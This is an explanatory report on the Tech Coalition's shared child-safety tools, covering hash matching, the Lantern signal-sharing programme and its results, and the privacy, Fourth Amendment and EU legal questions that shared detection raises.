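# The Tech Coalition's shared child-safety tools as a model for AI safety consortia

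## What is the Tech Coalition, and what did its members share before Lantern?

The Tech Coalition is an industry alliance whose members, 60 technology companies in 2026, work together against the online sexual abuse and exploitation of children. The members compete with one another but use common tools to detect this abuse, and since 2023 some of them have shared information about offenders through a programme called Lantern. AI companies face a comparable problem, because a person whom one company bans for misuse can open an account with another. They could try something similar through their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. At least one AI company already has a link to the Tech Coalition, whose *Annual transparency report 2025* lists a child-safety investigator from OpenAI among the Coalition's directors.

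The Coalition began in 2006 inside the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC is the US non-profit that receives companies' reports of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other media depicting the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. AOL, Yahoo, Microsoft, EarthLink and United Online together pledged $1 million. Government Technology's *Technology Coalition Established by National Center for Missing & Exploited Children* lists four aims: technology to disrupt the circulation of known images, a clearinghouse of those images for network operators, better tools for police, and research into how offenders hid. Ernie Allen, then NCMEC's president, compared the plan to the defences companies had already built against spam, phishing and viruses.

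The group stayed small for years. Sean Litton, its chief executive, told Harris (2024), in *Impunity has to be addressed*, that it incorporated separately some five to ten years after its founding and remained "a pretty informal coalition" until around 2020. The 2024 tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, lists 2015 as the year of formation and Delaware as the legal home. The Coalition is legally a business league, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, according to ProPublica's *Technology Coalition Inc*. The members elect the board, which consists of senior staff from member companies. Litton said that the Coalition does not lobby, that it admits only companies, and that its discussions are covered by a non-disclosure agreement, because people grow guarded when outsiders are in the room. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what the Coalition chooses to publish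 about itself.

Most of the Tech Coalition's members joined after June 2020, when it had 18. It had over 30 by the time of its *Annual Report 2022* and 47 at the end of 2024. Thirteen more joined in 2025, including Reddit, Nvidia and the image-model developer Stability AI.

### How hash matching works

Before Lantern, what members shared was mostly a way to recognise files that somebody had already identified. The method rests on a hash, a short code computed from a file. The Tech Coalition's *Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM) Identification and Reporting for U.S. Based Companies* (2022) describes roughly this sequence:

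1. A reviewer, at a company or at an organisation such as NCMEC, confirms that an image is CSAM.
2. Software computes the image's hash.
3. The hash goes onto a list that other companies can use.
4. When someone uploads a picture to one of those companies, its software hashes the picture and looks for a match on the list.
5. If it finds one, the company either sends the picture to a human moderator or reports it automatically. Practice varies from company to company.
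6. The company removes access to the picture, keeps a secure copy and reports it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which makes the report available to the relevant police force.

Companies share only hashes with each other, so none of them has to send an illegal image to a competitor. US law requires companies to report CSAM once they know of it, but searching for it is voluntary.

The method finds a lot of material because the same files circulate repeatedly. Facebook analysed the material it had reported to NCMEC in October and November 2020 and found that more than 90% was identical or visually similar to material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half of the total. The Tech Coalition (2021) published these figures in its first annual report.

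Hashes can be exact or perceptual. An exact hash, such as MD5, identifies a file bit for bit, so if someone saves the same picture in another format or adds a watermark, the copy gets an unrelated hash that doesn't match the list. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA or PDQ, encodes how the picture looks and changes little when someone resizes or lightly edits the image.

PDQ, whose design is public, shows how this is possible. According to the documentation of one version on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software packages, the program shrinks the picture, converts it to shades of grey and smooths it down to a grid of 64 by 64 points. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps only the 256 coarsest patterns. It writes a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others. The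 resulting 256 bits are usually written as 64 characters, each standing for four bits.

To compare two pictures, software counts the positions at which their bits differ, a number called the Hamming distance. PDQ's documentation treats two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. Suppose, in an invented case, that someone re-uploads a listed image with a small caption added, and that the new hash agrees with the listed one in 59 of its 64 characters. The other five compare as follows:

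| Listed hash | New upload | Differing bits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1001) | b (1011) | 1 |
| e (1110) | 6 (0110) | 1 |
| 4 (0100) | 2 (0010) | 2 |
| 7 (0111) | 5 (0101) | 1 |
| 0 (0000) | 8 (1000) | 1 |

The distance is 6, far below 31, so the software flags the upload. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits. If every bit were a fair coin toss, the standard deviation would be 8, so the threshold would be twelve standard deviations below the average and an accidental match would be almost impossible. Real pictures are less random than that, since many share the same broad composition.

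Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ for the Australian Federal Police and Monash University on 225,887 abuse images from ten police investigations. They altered each image in several ways and measured how far the hash moved, using a slightly stricter threshold of 30 bits. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the copies still matched, as did most copies with added text. A large opaque logo in the corner prevented a match in just over half of cases, though the team called that an extreme test. Cropping was worse. Removing less than 5% of the picture could push the distance past the threshold, and removing about 20% made the hash look almost random. Rotation beyond about five degrees had much the same effect. PDQ therefore works well on images changed by ordinary sharing, but poorly on images altered to escape detection.

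Even a perfect hash would recognise only images already on the list, so it would miss newly made ones. It also cannot detect grooming conversations, in which an adult works to win a child's trust, often before any image exists. Litton also gave Harris the example of sellers who post web addresses but no pictures. And a match on one service gives other companies no information about the person behind the account, who may meet a child on one platform, move the conversation to a second and collect payment on a third.

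### Who built the tools

The main image-hashing systems came from individual companies, and the Coalition's role was to spread them. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA with Dartmouth College in 2009. Google introduced CSAI Match for video in 2014, and Facebook released PDQ and a video counterpart in 2019. All three companies let others in the industry use their tools for free. Facebook (2020) presented its release partly as a way to let separate hash-sharing systems communicate.

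NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, hold the main lists, not the Coalition. At the start of 2022, NCMEC offered companies over 5 million CSAM hashes. Thorn, a US non-profit that builds child-safety software, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection keep other lists. Companies add their own hashes, but organisations outside the industry do much of the work of deciding what belongs on a list.

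The Coalition's own contribution was less visible and mostly practical. Companies need a licence to use PhotoDNA. The Coalition has been able to grant these licences since 2023 and extended this to qualifying non-members in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Its members also agreed on common labels for what they report. In the Coalition's published classification system, a letter gives the child's apparent age (A for before puberty, B for after its onset) and a number gives the conduct (1 for a sex act, 2 for a sexualised display that meets the US legal definition). The four labels, A1 to B2, help NCMEC staff sort a very large volume of reports and get to the most serious first. The Coalition also set up a hub with Thorn for sharing keywords associated with abuse. BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, counts the hub among the sharing arrangements that Lantern supplements.

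Sharing hashes took more engineering for video than for still images. Companies could all use common hash lists for images, but each large video platform had its own format, and a list in one format was useless to a company that used another. Chau reports in *Initial Results of the Tech Coalition Video Hash Interoperability Alpha Project* that NCMEC received 44.8 million video files in 2021, of which only 5.1 million were new. That year Litton described the planned remedy as a "translator" between formats, but the project the Coalition launched in March 2022 was simpler. NCMEC and Thorn rehashed more than 220,000 known videos in both Google's format and Meta's. Within six months both companies had found and reported copies that their earlier checks had missed, although Chau does not say how many. By the end of 2025 the project had hashed more than 784,000 videos, according to the Tech Coalition's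 *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. The approach depends on an organisation that holds the original videos, since the files must be hashed again for each new format.

The Coalition's surveys of its members give some idea of how widely they use hashing. In 2021 every member either used image hashing or was introducing it. PhotoDNA was the most common tool, used by 75% of members, followed by MD5 at 38%, and 54% hashed video. In the latest survey, for 2025, 37 of the 57 companies that answered used PhotoDNA, 21 used Thorn's hashing tool and 13 used PDQ. The number of PhotoDNA users has risen, but their share has fallen to 65%, probably because newer members run a wider range of services. Thirteen companies reported no video hashing, down from 17 a year earlier.

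Companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures count tools in use, so they give little indication of how much of a service each tool covers or how much it finds. They also suggest that many more companies checked uploads against hashes than contributed to NCMEC's industry list, to which only 38% of members added hashes or keywords in 2021.

### Project Protect

The informal group became a staffed organisation through Project Protect, a plan its 18 members announced in June 2020. The members ranged from Apple, Google and Facebook to smaller services such as Wattpad and Yubo, according to 9to5Mac. Litton explained the plan's five pillars to Fairbrother on the *Safeguarding Podcast* in October 2021: new technology, collective action with governments and civil society, independent research, knowledge-sharing among members, and transparency. The members promised a "multi-million"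 dollar fund for research and innovation, an annual progress report and a yearly forum with outside experts.

Reuters observed that the companies were making these pledges "as they fight off moves to limit encryption". End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so a company cannot check pictures in the message against a hash list on its own servers. A visible voluntary programme gave the industry something to show governments that wanted access to private messages, which may well explain the timing. The commitment still had real money behind it, as the Coalition's revenue rose from $257,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2020 and $6.2 million in 2021.

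Most of the pledges were kept. In 2019 the Coalition paid one officer about $80,000, and by 2024 it had eight employees. It published its first annual report and held its first forum in 2021. The research fund started with $1 million that year and had put over $2.75 million into 16 projects by 2025, so "multi-million" is accurate, but only just.

The Coalition has done less well on the promise that Reuters put first, to improve and standardise what companies disclose about abuse on their services. It produced a voluntary reporting framework in 2022. Two years later, 24 of the 45 members surveyed followed it fully or in part. In 2025, 42 of 57 did, which left 15 outside the framework. The Coalition had predicted such a jump in its 2024 report because the European Union's Digital Services Act required transparency reports by April 2025, and many members published their first as a result. Regulation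 therefore probably accounts for a good part of the progress on this pledge.

The technology pillar started with two projects. One was the work on video hashes. The other, which became Lantern, addressed what hash lists leave out. Litton told Fairbrother that members wanted to warn each other almost in real time, and about harmful actors as well as known images.

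## How does Lantern work, and what do its results show?

A small group of companies tested that idea for two years before the Tech Coalition launched Lantern in August 2023 and announced it in November. Participants share signals, pieces of information that may help another company find abuse on its own service. Some signals concern content, such as the hash of a known video, the URL of a page that hosts CSAM, or a code word that sellers use. Others concern people, such as the username or email address of an account that a company closed for grooming. In *Announcing Lantern*, Litton described signals as clues for further investigation and "not definitive proof of abuse".

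### One case from start to finish

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case that began when police asked Meta for information while investigating a man who had shared original abuse material of a child and seemed to be arranging further exploitation for money. Meta investigated and found attempts to set up meetings with minors in exchange for money, goods or services. It also found what looked like a network of people with direct access to children, including a mother and a babysitter who claimed to have abused minors.

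Before participants share anything, they act against a violation on their own service, for example by closing an account, removing a file or blocking a web address, and they report illegal activity to the authorities. Meta reported this case to NCMEC and shared signals about it through Lantern.

Someone at the company must review a violation by hand before the company uploads a signal about it. The company then attaches at least one tag from a common list of harms and records how severe the violation is. It can add the number of its NCMEC report or name other platforms the offender seems to use. The signal goes into ThreatExchange, a Meta-built platform that companies also use to share signals about malware, phishing and terrorism, according to Meta's *Get Started with ThreatExchange*. The uploader can show a signal to a whole predefined group or only to chosen teams at chosen companies,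 according to Meta's *ThreatExchange UI Overview*.

Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, used Meta's signals to search its own records. It found 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM, closed them, banned the users and reported the activity. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. Both companies had to investigate for themselves, because Lantern does not automate enforcement and participants may act only where they find a breach of their own rules. The Coalition says Block would have struggled to recognise these payments as abuse-related without Meta's signals and context. This is plausible because a transfer between two adults looks ordinary to a company that cannot see what the money is for.

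In the last step, a receiving company can give feedback by marking a signal as helpful or as something it has also seen, according to Meta's *React to/Give feedback on existing signals*. It can also tell the Coalition how many accounts, files or web addresses it acted on.

Police later confirmed that the information Meta shared had contributed to a multi-agency investigation and several arrests. However, they were already investigating before Lantern was involved, and the Coalition does not say whether anything Block or Microsoft found helped them. Lantern's clear contribution was the closure of the payment accounts and the action on Xbox, which Meta could not have done itself.

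### Who can join, and on what terms

To join Lantern, a company must first show that it can handle signals responsibly. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency Report 2023* lists seven requirements. Applicants need staff who will review signals by hand, published rules against child sexual exploitation, a public privacy policy that covers sharing data for safety purposes, and the ability to report illegal material. They also need an appeals process, internal procedures for sharing and using signals, and a commitment to comply with privacy law. Companies that meet these requirements then sign a legal agreement with the other participants.

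Passing does not entitle a company to share whatever it likes. Each signal has to meet five conditions:

- The law permits the company to share it.
- The agreement between participants covers it.
- It relates to a breach of the company's own rules against child sexual exploitation.
- The company's public terms and privacy policy allow for the sharing.
- Sharing it is necessary and proportionate to the violation.

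Every year participants also complete staff training and a compliance review. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* says that 25 of 26 companies passed and the other had to leave. In 2025, 30 of 31 passed, and the other had joined too late in December to take part. The checks rely partly on a survey that the companies fill in themselves.

Participation is free, and companies outside the Coalition can apply. The Coalition and its members pay for the programme, and Meta hosts the data at no charge. Free hosting makes it easier for small companies to join, but it adds to Lantern's dependence on Meta, which appears in all four case studies the Coalition published for 2025.

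Governments, police forces, charities and researchers cannot join Lantern. The Coalition says this is because Lantern exists to support voluntary efforts by industry. Police therefore learn of a case through the companies' reports to NCMEC and similar bodies, or by asking a company directly. The rule also prevents outside researchers from examining the signals to check how well they work.

Payment firms take part in Lantern on narrower terms, which the Coalition worked out in a pilot that began with Block and Western Union in August 2024. PayPal joined later. The firms sign an addendum that reflects US financial regulation, and they use a separate database, so they cannot see Lantern's general signals. Tech companies can choose to send them signals, but only after confirming a financial element such as a payment. Block (2025) argues that transaction patterns and account behaviour can help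 investigators identify abuse, but payment firms cannot send signals back to tech companies through Lantern.

### Enrolment and activity

Lantern had 12 participants at the end of 2023, 26 at the end of 2024 and 31 at the end of 2025. By mid-2026, the Tech Coalition's web page *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* gave the number as 35 and showed the logos of OpenAI, Nintendo, Sony Interactive Entertainment and Spotify. The joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States joined in September 2026. *TikTok commits to expanded child protection initiatives* (Hutchinson, 2026) gave the total as 38 companies.

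Not all participating companies are active. The Coalition counts a participant as engaged if it regularly shares signals, gives feedback on other companies' signals or reports results. Twelve companies met that standard in 2024 and 23 in 2025. The eight that did not meet it in 2025 included Adobe, Cloudflare, Zoom and Quora, one of Lantern's first participants. Only 15 companies contributed signals in 2025, up from eight in 2024.

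### Three years of figures

The Coalition's annual reports give the following totals. The first column includes the two-year pilot, so it covers a longer period than the other two.

| | To end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at year end | 12 | 26 | 31 |
| Companies supplying results | not published | 10 | 26 |
| **Signals shared** | **768,044** | **296,336** | **983,602** |
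| Web addresses | 277,197 | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 299,902 | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Account information | 154,748 | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 36,197 | 367 | 32,729 |
| **Enforcement actions** | | | |
| Accounts | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Pieces of content | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Web addresses | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |

Participants shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, but the growth was in web addresses, hashes and keywords. Account information fell by 87%, from 18% of all signals to less than 1%. The number of accounts that companies acted on fell by 69%, even though 26 companies supplied results, up from 10. (The Coalition also gives a lower count of 21 companies that shared outcomes in 2025, presumably because some of the 26 had none to report.)

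The drop in the number of accounts that companies told each other about does not fully explain why they found fewer offenders. That explanation fits 2024 and 2025 but not the earlier period, when participants shared by far the most account information and acted on the fewest accounts. Other kinds of signal can also lead to accounts. During the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega gave Meta web addresses that it had confirmed contained CSAM. Meta investigated related activity and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. This investigation probably led to about a third of all account actions up to the end of 2023, so a single large case, or the lack of one, can change a year's total considerably.

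The Tech Coalition offers two explanations relevant to the fall. One is that companies are still changing how they process signals and count results, so some of the year-to-year change reflects their methods. The categories also changed. For 2024, the Coalition published separate counts for web addresses that hosting companies removed (12,033) and those that other companies blocked their users from sharing (123,044). For 2025, it published one combined figure.

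The other explanation is that signals become outdated. Some relate to old activity that the receiving company has already found and dealt with, and offenders change their methods to avoid detection. The Coalition now wants companies to prioritise recent events and to share several details about each offender, which raises the chance that at least one detail will match.

Neither explanation accounts for why companies shared so little account information in 2025. The Tech Coalition had said in its 2024 report that it preferred smaller, higher-quality uploads, and participants may have become more selective about whom they named. If so, they were not as selective about hashes and web addresses.

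The fall in Lantern's totals in 2025 is weak evidence that the program became less effective, just as the jump in 2024 was weak evidence of success. The Coalition does not break the totals down by company, so a change at one large participant could have caused most of the fall. It also does not publish how many signals each company checked, or the upload date of the signal behind each result. A company may have closed an account in 2024 because of a signal shared in 2022.

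### How much difference does Lantern make?

The Coalition describes the results as "net new outcomes made possible by cross-industry collaboration". They are new in the limited sense that the totals exclude whatever the uploading company had already done. But the totals would still include an account that the receiving company might have found a week later through its own checks.

One of the Coalition's own cases shows that participants sometimes catch the same people independently. Meta shared signals about a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing CSAM. Roblox used the signals to find more accounts linked to a user it had previously banned, and Discord also found accounts to ban. Other signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. The Coalition fairly presents these matches as confirmation that the earlier bans were right.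 It is not known how often such matches occur, but the Coalition plans to record them from 2026, which would make the results much easier to interpret.

A proper test would need a comparison group. Lantern could hold back a random share of signals for a few weeks and see how many of the flagged accounts the receiving companies found anyway, but this would be hard to justify when a child might be in danger. A less troubling method would be to check each match against the receiving company's own detection records. The Coalition has published no comparison of either kind and no independent audit of its figures.

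An audit would probably have caught some small errors. The 2025 report gives the number of accounts acted on as 31,504 in most places but 31,485 in one. A summary page, the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*, swaps the totals for content and web addresses.

The Coalition argues that its figures are a minimum, since reporting is voluntary and some participants are still working out how to track results. For these reasons, the number of enforcement actions may well be higher than reported, but this doesn't help establish how many would have happened without Lantern.

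The Coalition credits Lantern with supporting 353,806 enforcement actions by the end of 2025, but that total counts accounts, files and web addresses together. Just over a third of it is web addresses that companies blocked users from sharing in 2024. Blocking an address is useful, but it achieves much less than stopping someone who is grooming a child.

The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals, though some are stronger than others. In the clearest case, Twitch shared signals that led Meta to the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be sexually exploiting several boys. Meta also found that he was posing as a teenage girl on Instagram, and public information suggested that he was head coach at a children's football academy in the UK. British police later confirmed his arrest. Twitch had already reported the activity to NCMEC, so police might have reached him anyway, but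 Meta's investigation led to a second report with further findings.

Another case from Brazil involved a 13-year-old girl who appeared to have distributed CSAM and may have abused her infant sibling. Police intervened during a live call and protected the infant. Meta had found the abuse itself and reported it to NCMEC, and police have no access to Lantern, so the rescue seems to have depended on Meta's report, although the Coalition titles the case "Signals help safeguard infant". Lantern helped other services respond, with Discord banning a user and Mega disabling a link and closing four accounts.

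Old signals can also be useful. A company that joined in 2024 compared Lantern's backlog with recent high-risk conversations on its own service. It found several users discussing the sexual abuse of their own children and reported them to NCMEC. Some of these users had produced new material. Many signals do go stale, but a rule that deleted all of them after a few months would have removed the ones that led to these reports.

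The Coalition chose to publish these cases. They show that Lantern can expose serious abuse that a company had not noticed, but not how often it does.

### Targeted and bulk sharing

The highest success rate the Coalition has published comes from a small experiment in 2024. One participant had noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts, posting CSAM and telling other users to contact them under particular usernames for more. The participant confirmed these usernames and sent them directly to one other company, where they were in use. That company investigated and took enforcement action on 73.5% of the usernames.

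This worked so well partly because a username leads straight to an account, which saved the second company from searching its whole service. The first company had also checked the names and could explain why they mattered, and the offenders were advertising, which made their purpose unusually clear. The result may not carry over to harder cases such as early grooming, where an adult's messages can look innocent. The Coalition did not publish the number of usernames or name the companies. The 73.5% is the share of leads that were good, not the share that the second company would otherwise have missed.

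The financial pilot also relied on selected leads, with less striking results. Tech companies sent payment firms 1,935 signals, which helped to start 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals, according to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*. The ratio may understate the signals' value, because several can concern the same person, but an investigation is also a lower bar than an enforcement action. Payment firms did best with signals tied to a confirmed transaction with a known date and amount, and often lacked enough context for the rest. Western Union said the leads on sextortion (blackmail using sexual images) were especially useful because police send it very few. The Coalition made the arrangement permanent, starting with US firms. Only members and participants can read the full pilot report.

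Participants uploaded an average of about 2,700 signals a day in 2025, far more than a small team could investigate by hand. To use hashes and web addresses in bulk, a company needs to connect its own software to ThreatExchange through an API, an interface that lets one program fetch data from another. Only five participants did so in 2025, up from two. Another 22 used ThreatExchange's web pages, and four had not finished setting up access, so many of the signals shared that year probably never reached the systems that could have matched them.

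This may improve. The Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a hackathon in spring 2026 where engineers from three companies used the API successfully for the first time and five more companies worked through the setup.

Bulk sharing may also be producing results already. Companies acted on 17,778 files in 2025, up from 7,048, as participants shared more hashes and more companies connected to the API. It is harder to judge how much Lantern added to ordinary hash matching, because the Coalition does not say how many of Lantern's hashes were missing from the lists that NCMEC and others already provide.

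On this evidence, targeted sharing seems better for finding offenders, while bulk sharing suits known files and links that software can check, though nobody has compared the two directly. The Coalition has been moving towards more targeted work. In 2025 it set up groups in which investigators from related industries review selected signals together, including one on grooming in games. As a precaution, when a signal concerns a minor who has abused someone else, the Coalition now expects the uploader to verify the need to share it, and works with participants to send it only to the company directly involved.

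## What does shared detection mean for privacy and for people wrongly flagged?

Lantern signals about people can include a user's name, date of birth, gender and contact details, according to BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023). The rules exclude passport and social security numbers, job and education details, and sensitive personal characteristics. By the end of 2025, companies had shared about 214,000 pieces of account information. They relied on their own findings, so the people flagged may never have been charged with a crime.

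### How one mistake spreads

Lantern's definition of early-stage grooming covers adults who persistently contact a child and behave inappropriately. The Tech Coalition lists possible signs, such as asking for the child's address or school and encouraging secrecy. Suppose a woman planning a surprise for her nephew does both in a game's chat. A reviewer who doesn't know they are related closes her account, and the company uploads her email address to Lantern with a grooming tag.

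A social network then finds an account with the same address. Its reviewer sees the tag but not the conversation. The network finds no breach of its own policies, so it should leave her account alone. But the tag may make her ordinary messages to other young relatives look suspicious, and if the network bans her, a third company may do the same. BSR expected such errors to become more likely as signals move between services and lose their context.

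The woman appeals to the game company and wins. The company must remove its signal, but the other two bans remain. She has to appeal to each company separately, possibly without knowing that a shared signal was involved. The Coalition's published rules don't describe any duty to alert companies that have already acted on it.

Mistakes about web addresses can affect more people, since a block applies to everyone who posts the link. The Coalition's 2024 report noted that most addresses carried only a general CSAM tag, possibly because companies had found them in advertisements or discussions and uploaded them after reviewing that context but not the page itself.

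Wrongful bans by individual companies are well documented. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in August 2022 on a father who had photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, photos and phone number. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. In July 2025 the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta reinstated their accounts after the BBC raised their cases with its press office.

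Neither report traced a ban to a shared signal, and no public case appears to have been traced to Lantern. The Google case began in February 2021, before Lantern's pilot. But the absence of known cases is weak evidence that sharing signals is safe, because a user has little chance of finding out that a ban started with another company's signal. The Google case shows that an appeals process can fail even when the police have cleared the user.

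### What BSR found and what the Coalition adopted

The Coalition commissioned BSR to assess these risks before Lantern's public announcement. Between April and August 2023, BSR consulted participating companies, child-rights and digital-rights organisations, and people whom the programme might affect. It used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and ranked each risk by how many people it could affect, how serious the harm would be, whether the harm could be repaired, and how likely it was. BSR supported the programme, concluding that companies needed to cooperate to address abuse across several platforms.

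BSR also found that most participants checked signals by hand, but others might act on them automatically. It attributed this difference partly to small moderation teams and partly to the law, since a company that fears liability for ignoring a signal may find it safer to remove everything flagged.

BSR was more worried about vague categories such as grooming than about CSAM, which has a fairly settled definition. Political campaigners have used the word "grooming" against LGBTQ people who discuss sexuality or gender. BSR gave the example of a US company that bans content on transgender health in the name of child safety and then shares signals about it. It also thought that sex workers, people of colour and speakers of less widely supported languages were more likely to be falsely accused, partly because moderation software makes more mistakes about some of these groups.

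The Tech Coalition replied that it had implemented nine of BSR's 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten, but it did not list which were which. Its later reports show progress on several. The annual staff training and the option of sharing a signal with selected companies both match BSR's advice. The Coalition has also adopted a policy on government requests, and BSR has done further reviews, including one on payment firms and one on AI-generated CSAM in 2025. In both, BSR again called for consistent use of the quality checks and strict enforcement of the compliance rules.

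The Coalition has made less progress on the recommendations that would have given outsiders a view of the programme. BSR proposed an advisory board with experts in child safety and digital rights, but neither the 2024 nor the 2025 report mentions one. The Coalition promised only to explore whether outside audits and access for trusted researchers were possible, and it has announced neither. BSR's explanation of this recommendation offers little help because it discusses who can report content on Twitch, and was apparently pasted in from another assessment. BSR also states that its work is not an audit.

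BSR further asked the Coalition to publish the number of unsubstantiated signals and wrongful account removals. The Coalition has published neither.

### Safeguards and their gaps

| Risk | Safeguard | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A company misjudges a user or lacks context | Staff review signals by hand before uploading them and before acting on them | The Coalition relies partly on companies' own accounts of their practice |
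| A company bans an innocent user | Every participant must offer appeals | The user must appeal to each company separately |
| Personal data stays in the database too long | Each type of signal has a retention limit | The 2024 and 2025 reports do not give the limits |
| A signal exposes or punishes a child | Uploaders make extra checks and send the signal only to the company concerned | It can be hard to tell a user's age |
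| Governments use Lantern to watch or target people | Participants refuse government contributions and disclose requests within 14 days | Companies must still obey valid legal orders |

The Tech Coalition has loosened its rule on minors since 2023, when it allowed no information about child or teenage users except hashes of CSAM. BSR advised keeping the ban unless evidence showed that sharing such data was necessary. In 2025 the Coalition introduced a special procedure that accepts signals about minors who abuse others. It says companies are detecting more of these cases, and the ones it describes are serious, but it has published no figures showing that sharing this data was necessary.

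Deletion figures don't measure how often signals are wrong. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, equal to 4.5% of the number they uploaded that year, though some of the deleted signals probably dated from earlier years. A company deletes a signal either because its retention period has ended or because a review shows that it no longer fits Lantern's purpose. The Coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal, so nobody can tell which reason applied. The figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody notices, because those signals stay in the database.

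Companies had shared more than 207,000 pieces of account information by the end of 2024, but only 453 of the deleted signals were of this type. Most of this personal data therefore seems to have stayed in Lantern throughout 2025. Old signals have occasionally exposed serious abuse, but keeping them also prolongs the risk to anyone wrongly listed.

### Government requests and the Fourth Amendment

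BSR warned that a central database of suspects would attract government interest. In 2024 three participants told the Coalition that they had received requests for information related to Lantern. The Coalition asked each company for details, but did not publish which governments were involved, what they wanted or whether they got it. Its 2025 report gives no figure for requests. The Coalition's policy is for staff to reject requests where they can, respond only where the law requires it and disclose as little as possible.

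Keeping governments out also protects prosecutions. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, so a company may scan its own service without a warrant. But if officials direct the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence. This is one reason US law leaves searching voluntary. If police could upload usernames to Lantern, defence lawyers could argue that every resulting search was a government search.

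Three appeals cases show where a private search ends:

- In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. An analyst at NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental body or agent and had searched further than AOL had.
- In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported four attachments after a hash match, but none of its staff had looked at them. An investigator then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment.
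- In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with *Wilson* on very similar facts. It still admitted the evidence because police had acted in good faith.

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have taken the opposite view, reasoning that a hash match already makes a file's content virtually certain. Until the Supreme Court settles the question, a company that receives a hash through Lantern has a practical reason to view the matching file before reporting it. The check protects an innocent user from a bad hash and lets police view the same file without a legal dispute.

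A police request can still influence Lantern indirectly, despite the ban on government contributions. The Meta investigation that led Block to close Cash App accounts began with a police request. Nothing suggests that police asked Block to search, so a Fourth Amendment challenge to Block's findings would be weak.

### European privacy law

In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies have needed an exception to scan them for abuse. The exception covered messaging, webmail and internet telephony, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*. It lapsed on 3 April 2026. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy directive derogation fail* (2026) had earlier reported an impasse between the Parliament and the member states.

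In July, members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting a new exception, but it survived because rejection needed an absolute majority of 360. Parliament then excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from the exception, and the member states accepted the change on 23 July. The resulting Regulation 2026/1881 allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028. From February 2027, companies that scan messages under it must publish their error rates and false positives (Alexandersson, 2026, *Chat Control 2*).

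Permanent rules remain unsettled in early December 2026. Negotiators have provisionally left out encrypted messages, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), but disagree on whether companies may scan for new images and grooming. Parliament also insists that scanning be targeted and approved by a judge, which the Commission and the member states oppose (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). The next talks are due on 8 December.

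A company could therefore have lawfully received a hash through Lantern in May 2026 and still had no clear legal basis for checking it against private messages in the EU. The exception does not cover public posts, so they were not affected.

A company also needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to share account data, most plausibly its "legitimate interests". It must then show that the interest is genuine, that the sharing is necessary and that the user's rights do not outweigh it. It must also tell users about the sharing, keep the data accurate, and delete it when it is no longer needed. The GDPR generally forbids purely automated decisions with serious effects on a person, which is another reason for manual review.

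The legal basis is less secure for two reasons. Article 10 of the GDPR allows companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law authorises it, and lawyers can argue over whether an unproven suspicion counts as such data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case involving Meta, that helping police to fight crime is not in principle a legitimate interest of a private company. Participants can reply that they share signals to keep their own services safe. But some told BSR that their lawyers had advised against taking part, and similar caution may have contributed to the fall in account signals in 2025.

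### The case for sharing and the case against

Child-safety groups argue that the children in the images also have a right to privacy, which is violated each time someone shares a file. BSR cites a survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in which 70% of survivors constantly worried that someone would recognise them. Child-safety groups can also point to an earlier gap in EU law, which began in December 2020. Facebook switched off some of its scanning, and NCMEC counted 58% fewer reports concerning the EU over 18 weeks. The drop does not mean there was less abuse, and some of the missing reports could have led police to a child.

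Digital-rights groups object above all to searching everyone to find a few offenders. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, partly because of the number of false alarms. Suppose software checks a billion messages, of which 10,000 involve grooming. If it catches all of those but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it produces about a million false alarms, and 99% of its flags are wrong.

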